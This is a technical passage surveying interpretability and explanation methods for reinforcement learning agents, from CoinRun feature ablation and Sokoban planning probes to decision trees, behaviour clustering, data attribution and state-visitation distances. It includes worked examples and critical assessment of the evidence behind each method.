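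Researchers can check saliency maps without an expert. Huber and colleagues compared five ways of making them on four Atari games. They tested whether each map depends on what the network has learned, and they degraded the input to see whether the highlighted regions affect the agent's decisions. They found that the best method depends on the situation. But a map can pass both tests without supporting a claim like "the agent aims at tunnels".

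Some papers still interpret an agent's network without testing the interpretation. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Pandev (2025) trained agents on ten CoinRun levels and concluded from heat maps that a curiosity-driven agent focused on meaningful parts of the scene, but did not change the scene to check. This small, single-author project is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

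### Naming and removing features in CoinRun

In 2020, a team of researchers edited an agent's network to test their interpretation of it. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. It had no memory, so it chose each action based on a single 64-by-64 image. The team focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns, because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret.

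They began with attribution. Let A(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value estimate. The attribution to each activation is

A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where the multiplication is element by element. In practice, this means scaling all the activations up from zero to their actual levels in ten steps, recording at each step how strongly the value responds to each activation, averaging those responses and multiplying by the activation. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero. Positive numbers are good news for the agent and negative numbers are bad news.

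The layer had 32 channels, each of which responded to a pattern wherever it occurred in the image. To get a shorter list, the team *factorised* the attributions. They put the attributions from a few thousand observations in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. An algorithm then approximated the table with a few combinations of channels. Sparse autoencoders, a later tool, also break activations into features.

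The algorithm's combinations came without names, so the researchers labelled each one by hand after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. Some labels were simple, such as "coin", but others were less certain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one ended in a question mark.

These labels let the team trace the agent's mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared the agent could not avoid it. In another case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show what the tool can do but not how often it works.

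They then removed a feature to see whether its label was right. To remove the "buzzsaw" feature, which corresponds to a direction v in activation space, they changed the next layer's weights so that the component of the activations along v had no effect on that layer. If the label is right, the agent should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version of the agent failed, by cause.

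| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| "Buzzsaw" removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| "Enemy moving left" removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Failures at buzzsaws rose about 34-fold while other failures hardly changed, which strongly supports the label. But the last row shows that the label was incomplete. When the team left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase that complete blindness to buzzsaws would. The network must have had other ways to detect them, and by repeating the edit the team could reach only about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.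 An analyst who saw only the first two rows could easily have concluded that this feature was the network's only buzzsaw detector.

### When the coin moves

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin always comes with a wall at the end of the level, which makes attribution ambiguous. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same, but the attributions would be quite different. The team suspected that such correlations explained why some features' attributions had the opposite sign to what the team expected.

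Researchers later used the same tools to investigate why a CoinRun agent heads for the end of the level when the coin is elsewhere. One of the tools' developers agreed with them about the agent's goal but raised several problems with how they had interpreted the network. During training, the game had displayed the agent's speed as grey squares in the corner of the screen. The test levels lacked these squares, so they differed from the training levels in more than the position of the coin.

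The researchers had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to look at and to calculate the attributions. A coin feature could still have had some effect on the value estimate but been too weak to make the list. If the coin feature did matter less in these levels, the early layers might have responded less to the coin, or the later layers might have given that response less weight. The critic thought it was probably a mixture of both.

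Labelling a feature by looking only at the patches that activate it most strongly can exaggerate the role of one object. In the original work, every example patch for the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature contained a buzzsaw, yet during play the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. An analyst needs to know a lot about how the tool works to spot problems like these, because the pictures look equally convincing with or without them.

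### Do features become readable when training is varied?

The CoinRun team found readable features only when the agent had trained on many different levels, so they proposed the *diversity hypothesis*. It holds that a network will usually develop readable features for one aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough in training. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorise them, so it has little need for a general coin detector. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, but its rules are simple and it has only a handful of visual patterns. This would explain why the team could read the layer that picks out objects but had trouble with the layers before and after it.

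To test this, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two training runs for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. The table gives some of the results from the first run.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable, researcher 1 | Interpretable, researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.81% | 52.5% | 8.75% |
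| 1,000 | 74.93% | 11.25% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 97.53% | 90% | 56.25% |
| 100,000 | 99.25% | 91.25% | 70% |

Both researchers found many more interpretable features in the agents trained on the most levels, which also did better in new levels. But they disagreed widely about individual agents. For the agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could also sometimes guess how varied the training had been, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The team called the ratings subjective and noisy and the hypothesis "highly unproven", which seems fair. Still, the results suggest that an agent with too little variety in its training is more likely to fail in new situations and may also be the hardest to read.

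### Starting from a hypothesis

An analyst can also decide what to look for before examining the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent had no built-in means of simulating future moves, but earlier work had found that it did better when given extra time to compute before acting.

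Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer is up, down, left, right or never. The network's layers keep the shape of the board, with 32 activations for each square, so the researchers knew where to look for these facts. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply the 32 activations by a set of weights for each answer and choose the answer with the highest total. With five answers, a probe has only 160 weights and therefore little capacity to work out the plan by itself.

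The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the network stores the agent's future moves in a simple form. The predictions read from the agent's activations also became more accurate while the experimenters made it wait five steps before acting.

A probe can pick up information that the network holds but never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the network's activations to test whether the agent's behaviour would change. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random weights of similar size. They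 ran each test on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random weights matters because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The averages for random weights are rough, because results varied a lot between the five sets. The gap is large in most rows but smallest for box routes in layer 1, so the evidence there is weaker.

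This evidence is better than the evidence for the tunnel claims, because Bush and colleagues stated in advance what the activations meant and how altering them should change the agent's behaviour. They also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The method would also be harder to apply to a network that doesn't preserve the layout of its surroundings, because the analyst wouldn't know where in the network to look for each square.

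### What a test can settle

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The interventions directly test whether plans influence actions. The evidence for evaluation is mostly pictures in which the predictions read from the network first show an obvious route for a box, then switch to a longer route that works. They interpret this switch as the agent realising that the first route is not feasible. That is plausible and fits the improvement during the wait, but a network that gradually corrects its predictions without comparing plans might produce similar pictures.

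An experiment can therefore check whether a feature affects behaviour, how much, and what else it affects. Someone who doubts the analyst can repeat the edit and count the failures. The analyst must still choose which features to examine, name them, and decide whether a word like "planning" fits what they find. In Sokoban, people who knew the game well chose the two facts about each square, and the probes would not have revealed a third fact that nobody had thought to define.

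## Can behaviour be described without an expert who names it first?

Methods that describe an agent without examining its network often have the same limit as the Sokoban probes. An expert chooses the terms of the description, so it leaves out any behaviour that doesn't fit them.

### Sentences and causal graphs

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets robots describe their policies in words and answer questions from the people who work with them. A programmer first writes *predicates*, statements that are true or false in each state, and gives each one a phrase such as "the pill is on the left". To answer "when do you turn left?", the system looks for a combination of predicates that is true in the states where the agent turns left and false in the others.

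In the T-shaped maze, "at the junction" and "the pill is on the left" are enough to describe when the pill-following agent turns left. Without the predicate about the pill, no combination of the remaining predicates separates its left turns from its right turns, so the answer can't include the reason it turns left. Hayes and Shah say their system lets non-experts diagnose faults. That may be right, but by choosing the predicates, the programmer has already determined which faults the robot can describe.

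Predicates also don't show cause and effect. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues add it with a graph that an analyst draws by hand. Its nodes are state variables, and its arrows show which variables affect others under each action. Equations then give the size of each effect. Their simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II has 4 actions and 9 state variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) counts one equation per action-variable pair in such a model, which makes 36.

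Suppose the arrows run from barracks to soldiers, and from soldiers to destroyed enemy buildings. The system can then explain that the agent built barracks to get more soldiers and destroy more buildings. To answer "why not attack instead?", it predicts what attacking would have led to and reports the difference. If the analyst leaves out an arrow, no explanation can include that effect.

The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions significantly better than people who received two alternatives. They were also more satisfied, but did not trust the agent significantly more. This is a gain on the prediction test, but weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes the graph as capturing causal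 relationships in the agent's knowledge of the world. But the analyst drew the graph, so an agent that built barracks out of habit would get the same explanation.

### A tree that misses the crash

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains such a tree to imitate a network's policy, so that people can read the tree instead of the network. Someone has to choose which features the questions can refer to, and they can choose badly.

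A delivery cart drives down a corridor to a closed door and makes 50 decisions on the way. Its network receives the distance to the door, the cart's speed and a brightness reading from a camera. The cart speeds up when it is slow and otherwise holds its speed, until its last decision, two metres from the door, when it brakes. But if sunlight falls on the camera, the cart doesn't brake and hits the door. This happens in 5 of 1,000 recorded runs. An analyst who thinks that brightness is irrelevant fits a tree to distance and speed alone:

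- If the door is within two metres, brake.
- Otherwise, if the speed is below 1 metre per second, speed up.
- Otherwise, hold the speed.

The tree matches the agent on 49,995 of 50,000 decisions. But a cart that followed the tree would never crash, while the agent's cart crashes in one run in 200.

A bigger tree would not help, because distance and speed are the same at the last decision whether or not the cart brakes. Giving the five crashes more weight would not help either, because with enough weight the tree would predict that the cart never brakes and be wrong about the other 995 runs. A tree that gives probabilities would put the chance of not braking at 0.5%, which matches the record but makes the fault look random. The chance is 0 in the shade and 1 in sunlight, so on a sunny route the cart would crash every time. If the analyst had included brightness, one more question would have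 fixed the tree.

There were only three inputs, so the analyst could easily have included them all. When an agent sees images, someone first has to turn the pixels into features, and it is much easier to leave out the one that matters.

Expert knowledge can also help to find faults. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from an agent's decisions in games such as Pac-Man. One rule is to go north when the nearest pellet is to the north, a certain ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. An expert then specifies symmetries of the game, for example that a rule for going north should have a counterpart for going south. If the agent scores higher when the researchers make it follow the extended rule, it had evidently not learned to act that way in the mirrored situation. The researchers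 found weaknesses in all eleven environments they tried, but the method can only find weaknesses that the expert's symmetries reveal.

### Asking for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai and Amir, 2025) lets users query a collection of recorded runs. A user specifies how a clip should start and end and what may happen in between. The system translates this query into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and plays the clips that match. For example, in a driving game, a user can ask for clips in which the agent starts behind another car in lane 1 and ends in lane 4.

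Amitai and Amir found that ordinary users could write such queries and that the tool helped them identify faulty behaviour. *ASQ-IT* (2023), an earlier paper on the system, reports that the tool was more useful for debugging than a fixed explanation and that its users were more open to new hypotheses.

Unlike the tree, clips can show things that nobody defined as a feature. A user could ask for runs in which the cart reaches the door while still moving, a query that needs only distance and speed. The results would include the five crashes, and the user might notice the sunlight in all of them. But the user has to think of asking, and the runs must include the behaviour. Users also have to write the query with the designers' predicates, so they can't simply ask for "risky" behaviour. Rachum and colleagues add that these predicates are either true or false, so a query can't capture behaviour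 that varies by degree.

### Letting an algorithm look for patterns

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, object that the task knowledge many methods need may not be available. They automate the search for a reason why an agent behaves unexpectedly. In their example, a taxi surprises an observer by going somewhere else before it heads for its passenger. A program changes the taxi's environment, trains the taxi again and checks whether it now does what the observer expected. The taxi takes the expected route when it can drive without fuel, but not when it can drive through walls, so the detour was probably a trip to the petrol station. A person still has to supply the expected behaviour and a list of changes to try, and the program can't find the fuel rule if it isn't on that list.

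Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, remove more of the expert's role. Their method starts from recorded runs and needs no predicates, expected behaviour or names. At each step, a network compresses the states and actions so far into a list of numbers z. The method then replaces z with the nearest entry in a learned codebook:

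code(z) = the entry cᵢ with the smallest ‖z − cᵢ‖²

A second network has to predict the next states from these codes, which pushes the codes to carry information about what the agent is doing.

Small differences can give the same behaviour several codes, so the method then groups the codes. It links them according to how often one follows another and how far apart they are, then uses an algorithm called spectral clustering to divide them into clusters, each of which counts as one behaviour. The published formula for a link's strength adds the squared distance between two codes, so less similar codes get a stronger link. This is the reverse of the stated aim and may just be a misprint.

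The method trains a separate model to imitate the actions in each cluster, then attributes an agent's action to the cluster whose model makes the closest prediction. One model is always closest, so the method assigns a cluster even to an action unlike anything in the recordings.

Rishav and colleagues tested this on runs from partly trained agents in three environments.

| Environment | Codes | Clusters | Two of the names |
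|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 128 | 10 | "Bounding gait", "Leaping, accelerating" |
| A grid maze with lava and two goals | 16 | 12 | "Crossing lava", "Stuck at obstacle/wall" |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | 128 | 10 | "Filling oxygen", "Agent killed" |

The researchers supplied these names themselves. They report no user study or outside judges, and they describe the attribution as highly accurate without giving a figure. Seven of the 32 clusters are named only "exploration variety" or "transition stage". In one place they describe one of the robot's clusters as running on the hind legs, and in another as running on the front legs. They also say that some clusters' meanings are hard to verify by eye, such as the maze cluster "stuck at obstacle/wall". Human judgement also affected the clusters themselves, because the researchers tuned the weight on distance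 to get clusters that people could interpret.

A cluster with a clear name may still have little effect on how well the agent does. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, propose to test this by removing clusters one at a time. They cut an agent's runs into segments of 20 steps, cluster the segments, and train one imitator on all of them and others with one cluster left out. If the full imitator scores 100 for speed and the one trained without leaps scores 80, the relative change is 0.2.

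The agents have two goals, such as moving fast and saving energy. The test looks for clusters of data whose removal helps one goal and harms the other, because a drop in both may only mean that the remaining data are poor. It measures how much an imitator depends on seeing the leaps, but it can't show why the original agent learned to leap.

### Tracing behaviour to training records

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in the training data. Their method works with PPO, a common algorithm that trains on one batch of records at a time. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and some of the agent's estimates.

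The analyst chooses a *target*, a number that depends on the network, such as the log-probability of braking in a certain scene. Some direction of change in the network's parameters raises the target fastest, and each training record also pushes the parameters in some direction. The influence of record z is the inner product of the two:

I(z) = ⟨∇f, ∇L(z)⟩

Here f is the target, L(z) is the record's part of the training objective, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest increase. Suppose a network has two parameters and the target's gradient is (3, 1). A record with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so it pushed the target up, while one with gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −2, so it pushed the target down.

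Hu and colleagues applied this to a driving agent that learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had seemed better than average or another action had seemed worse, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came from scenes where the agent was close behind another car. Near the end, the scores were mostly noise. This describes how the habit formed in more detail than the reward record could, but the researchers had picked the action and the scene themselves.

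Hu and colleagues also used an estimate of the return as the target. Records that lowered this estimate often contained a wrong estimate of how good an action was. Dropping harmful records let agents match the results of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while dropping records at random made training worse. The scores are therefore useful, but Hu and colleagues say that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. A score doesn't tell us what the agent would have done without the record, because removing the record would change the agent slightly, and the changed agent would then collect different data.

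Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *RL-IF* that, in a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that looked harmful within one round were helpful over several. They developed a score that tracks a record's effect through later rounds. To test it, they removed sets of records, retrained simulated robots over two rounds with newly collected data, and compared the results with the scores' predictions. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

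| Score | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn, the gradient method that Hu and colleagues adapted | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Score that follows later rounds | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The new score did better, but both correlations are still weak. Even so, filtering records with a version of the new score that takes less compute cut the number of runs needed to reach a given performance by an average of 42.8%. Filtering can work with noisy scores because it only has to remove more bad records than good ones. But an analyst who wants to know why an agent tailgates needs accurate scores for particular records, and these results give little reason to rely on those.

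### Three proposals for a named behaviour

Rachum and colleagues suggest applying three existing methods to a behaviour measure, a number that represents how strongly a policy shows a behaviour. They implemented no explanation method, so these proposals are untested.

One proposal is to use the behaviour measure as the target in data attribution, so that the scores estimate which records made tailgating stronger or weaker in a given round. These scores would still have the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found.

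Another approach is to use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill together, but none can do so alone. A party's Shapley value is the difference it makes by joining the others, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Each party gets one third of the credit, despite the difference in size.

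The features an agent observes take the place of the parties. Hiding a feature means averaging the agent's action probabilities over the states it visits that match the features still known. In the cart example, we can look at the probability of *not* braking at the last decision in sunlight, ignoring speed for simplicity.

| What is known | Probability of not braking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9801 |
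| Brightness | 1 |
| Distance | 0.005 |
| Both | 1 |

The first value is high because the cart brakes in only 995 of its 50,000 decisions. Brightness adds 0.0199 if it comes first and 0.995 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about 0.507. Distance lowers the probability by 0.9751 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about −0.488. Being close to the door therefore makes the cart more likely to brake, and the sunlight cancels that effect. The Shapley values identify the cause missing from the tree, but only because brightness was one of the features.

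Beechey and colleagues already use Shapley values to explain the probability of an action in a single state. Shapley values are linear, so if a measure of behaviour averages these probabilities over several scenes, its Shapley values are the averages of the values for each scene. Extending the method to behaviour therefore looks like a fairly small step. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and reaches about a million with 20. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

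The remaining proposal adapts COUNTERPOL, a method that Deshmukh and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen return. Rachum and colleagues would replace the return with a behaviour measure m and look for the policy π that minimises

|m(π) − m\*| + k · D(π₀, π)

where m\* is the desired level of the behaviour, π₀ is the original policy, D measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and k sets how much that difference counts. The result might show, for example, that to crash less often a car should slow down more when another car is close ahead. But several different changes may be equally small, and the search could end at any of them. If the measure covers only a few scenes, the new policy might also improve in those scenes and nowhere else.

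Rachum and colleagues explained one behaviour by hand. They trained an agent in a driving simulator and chose six scenes in which its action led to a crash two steps later. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right, then began to drive faster and crash more. They attribute this to the reward, because driving faster added more to it than the crashes took away. The explanation is plausible, but it came from people who knew the reward and looked at how its parts changed during training.

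### What a person still has to do

Algorithms can find common patterns without help, but may miss rare ones. The cart fails to brake in only 5 of 50,000 decisions, and it often holds its speed in ordinary driving too, so clustering could easily group those five decisions with the ordinary ones. It might also put crashes in their own cluster, as it did with the agent's deaths in Seaquest, but that cluster would not reveal the role of the sunlight.

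Tracing a cause requires a target behaviour, which a person currently has to choose. A cluster could perhaps serve as the target instead, measured by how closely the agent's actions match those of the cluster's imitator. Rishav and colleagues stop after assigning actions to clusters, and Hu and colleagues start from an action they chose, so neither study tests this.

A cluster with only a number would still mean little to someone operating the agent, and a wrong name could mislead them. To check the names, researchers could show unlabelled clips to people who did not build the system and see whether they describe a cluster in the same way and can pick out new examples of it.

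Someone also has to decide whether a behaviour matters. Running into a wall wastes a step in a grid maze, but it could be a serious fault in a warehouse robot. Unless the reward penalises collisions, the recorded states, actions and rewards may look the same in both cases, so an algorithm that has only those records can't determine which one to report.

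## How are agents compared by the states they visit?

An agent's visitation distribution is the share of time it spends in each state. If one version of an agent spends 10% of its time on a risky shortcut and the next version spends 40%, their visitation distributions will differ, even if nobody thought to define "taking the shortcut" as a behaviour to track. Several methods measure how far apart two such distributions are.

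### Why not compare actions?

Counting how often two agents choose different actions in the same list of states can be a misleading way to compare them. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) used three small grids to show how in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. For each pair of policies, they added up the differences in action probabilities over all the open squares. They then compared this total with the differences in how often the policies visited each square in 10,000 runs.

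In one grid experiment, making the environment more random reduced the effect of an agent's choices on where it went. Two agents that chose differently then came to visit the same squares, so the distance between their visits shrank even though the distance between their actions stayed the same.

In another grid, a doorway leads to the far side. Two policies choose the same action in almost every square, but only one moves through the door, so the other never reaches the far side. If they differ in one of 20 open squares, their action distance is only 5% of the maximum, however much of the grid lies beyond the door.

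The remaining grid has squares that neither agent can reach. The policies differ only in those squares, so the agents' visits are the same, but the differences produce a large action distance.

Trained agents show similar effects. *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Stork, Zaefferer et al., 2020) compared agents in a maze with 22 positions. The best agent and the tenth-ranked one acted differently at only one position, where the tenth-ranked agent ran into a wall. The best agent differed much more from the third-ranked one, which reached the goal by another route. Part of that difference came from positions that at least one of the two had never visited, where even the best agent would sometimes walk into walls.

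How much two agents seem to differ also depends on the states in which they are compared. Stork and colleagues compared the best of 3,648 pendulum-balancing agents with the one ranked 1,000th. The two chose different actions in 33% of the states the best agent visited, 24% of those the 2,000th-ranked agent visited, and only 4% of those the 3,500th-ranked agent visited. The 3,500th-ranked agent's runs ended after a few steps, probably because it drove its cart straight to the edge, and the two better agents reacted similarly in such situations.

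One compromise is to weight each difference in actions by how often the agent visits the state, as *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its geometry of policies. This removes the unreachable squares from the comparison, but it doesn't solve the doorway problem, because a doorway the agent passes through once per run gets little weight.

Comparing only the visited states also misses some differences, since two agents can visit the same states while choosing different actions that have the same effect. Recording the action along with each state fixes this. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that if two policies have the same state-action distribution, they visit the same states and choose each action there with the same probability.

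### Two distances in a three-state example

In the earlier example of the agent with the shortcut, the shares of time spent on the safe route, on the shortcut and at the goal are p = (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) for the old version and q = (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) for the new one.

The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)| = ½ (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30

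A total variation distance of 0.3 between two agents' state distributions means that 30% of one agent's visits would have to move to other states to match the other agent's distribution. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no state in common.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* uses ratios instead:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) ln(q(s) / p(s))

The safe route contributes 0.30 × ln 0.5, or −0.21. The shortcut contributes 0.40 × ln 4, or 0.55, and the goal contributes nothing. The total is about 0.35 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two versions gives 0.28 nats, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction. Some researchers add the two directions to get a symmetric number.

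The choice between these distances is a heuristic, and it matters most for rare states. Suppose the old version never took the shortcut, so p = (0.70, 0, 0.30). The total variation distance is then 0.40, but the KL divergence is infinite because it divides by zero. Programs usually avoid this by adding a tiny constant to every share. Here a constant of 10⁻⁸ gives about 6.7 nats and a constant of 10⁻⁴ gives about 3.1, so the result depends on an arbitrary setting.

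### When there are too many states to list

Most agents move through states described by continuous numbers, such as positions and speeds, and rarely visit exactly the same state twice. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) uses visitation distributions to arrange many policies in a space with few dimensions. It notes that computing a KL divergence directly is often intractable for continuous states. Analysts have to estimate it from recorded runs.

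Analysts first have to choose which features of the state to record. For example, two carts that drive down the same corridor at different steady speeds spend the same share of their time in each part of it. Comparing only their positions shows no difference between them, but including speed does. When the states are images, analysts usually need another network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and the comparison then depends on what information that network keeps.

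Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give states visited later in a run. The usual definition of the visitation distribution gives later visits less weight, but Kanervisto and colleagues count every recorded state equally. If two agents behave differently only late in their runs, they will look more different under the equal count.

The simplest estimate divides each feature into bins and counts the visits to each combination of bins, or cell. Kanervisto and colleagues use ten bins per feature and take the total variation distance between the counts. This makes 1,000 cells for the three features of a pendulum task, but 10²⁴ for the 24 features of a two-legged walking robot. Wide bins can hide a change in behaviour, and narrow ones can make an unchanged agent appear to have changed. For example, two samples of ten visits from an agent that spreads its time evenly over 1,000 cells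 would share hardly any cells, so they would look almost completely different. The bins also run from the lowest to the highest value in all the data, so adding an agent with more extreme values changes the bins for all the others.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short program for detecting drift after deployment. The program compares one feature at a time, with 30 bins for each, so the number of cells doesn't multiply with each added feature. But it can miss changes in how features combine. Suppose a cart used to drive fast far from a door and slowly near it, then began to do the opposite. The distributions of speed and distance could both stay the same.

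Another option is to summarise each agent's states with a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution given by a mean and a covariance. This is fast because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. But the method assumes that the states form one cluster. Suppose one agent spends half its time one metre to the left of a junction and half one metre to the right, while another agent's positions follow a bell curve centred on the junction with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Both agents have the same mean and standard deviation, so the method would give a KL divergence of zero.

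A classifier can find differences between the visits without assuming that their distributions have a particular shape. In the three-state example, it would learn from equal numbers of visits by the two versions to predict which version made each visit. For a visit to the shortcut, the ideal classifier gives the new version a probability of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10), or 0.8. The odds are therefore 4 to 1, which is the ratio of the two visit rates. Averaging the logarithm of the odds over all the new version's visits gives the KL divergence of 0.35. Kanervisto and colleagues compute a slightly different distance from the same ratios. Because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, they train one classifier per agent, rather than one per pair, to separate its states from all the other agents' states. The classifier's size and training time are heuristic choices.

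All of these methods ignore the order of the states. To account for order, Kanervisto and colleagues also adapted an earlier method that trains one network to compress each run into a short code and a second network to predict each next state from that code and the previous state. They describe an agent by fitting a Gaussian to the codes of its runs. The codes carry little information if the second network can predict the next state from the previous one alone.

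### Policy supervectors

Kanervisto and colleagues' own proposal applies an idea from speaker recognition to agents. Engineers in that field describe a voice by how it differs from a model of many voices.

They first pool the states from all the agents and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the pool as several overlapping clusters. Each cluster k has a weight wₖ, a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. They then shift the means towards the states of one agent at a time:

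μ̂ₖ = αₖ Eₖ + (1 − αₖ) μₖ, with αₖ = nₖ / (nₖ + r)

Here nₖ is roughly the number of the agent's states that belong to cluster k, Eₖ is the average of those states, and r sets how much data it takes to move a mean. In all the paper's experiments, r is 16. If a cluster has a mean of 0 and an agent has 48 states in it that average 2, then α is 48/64, or 0.75, and the mean shifts to 1.5. With only 16 states it would shift to 1, because a smaller sample has less influence.

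Joining the shifted means into one long list gives the agent's *policy supervector*. The distance between agents i and j is

d(i, j) = ½ Σₖ wₖ ‖(μ̂ᵢₖ − μ̂ⱼₖ) / σₖ‖²

which is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two shifted mixtures. If another agent never visits the cluster above, its mean stays at 0. With a weight of 0.2 and a spread of 1, the cluster then adds ½ × 0.2 × 1.5², or 0.225, to the distance.

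Because only the means move, the distance can stay the same when an agent changes how often it visits a cluster. Suppose the mixture has one tight cluster for each state in the shortcut example. The average of an agent's states on the shortcut is the same whether it spends 10% or 40% of its time there, so the means don't shift and the distance between the two versions is zero. If a cluster were broad enough to cover both routes, its mean would shift. Kanervisto and colleagues note that the weights and spreads could be adapted too, which should solve this problem, but then their formula for the distance would no longer apply.

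### How well the estimates work

Kanervisto and colleagues tested the methods on five control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. They trained three agents per task with PPO and saved 100 versions of each. They compared the versions using 10 to 100 runs of each, and repeated the sampling three times.

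They checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in return. They also measured how much the distances varied between repetitions and how much they differed from the values obtained with 100 runs.

| Method | Main heuristic choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in bins | Ten bins per feature | Stable and informative, but ran out of memory on the walking robot |
| One Gaussian | States form one cluster | Tracked differences in return, but needed many runs |
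| Classifier | Network and length of training | Tracked differences in return, but needed many runs |
| Trajectory encoder | Network and length of training | Performed poorly and took four days on the walking robot |
| Policy supervector | 64 clusters, r of 16 | More stable, even with few runs |

The supervectors did well, but the test favours them slightly. Kanervisto and colleagues chose 64 clusters because that number gave the lowest overall error and variation in these same experiments. In some tasks, one to four clusters gave the most stable results. Judging supervectors by differences in return is also awkward, because the main reason to compare visited states is to find differences that the return misses. Kanervisto and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that rewards in these tasks depend closely on the states visited.

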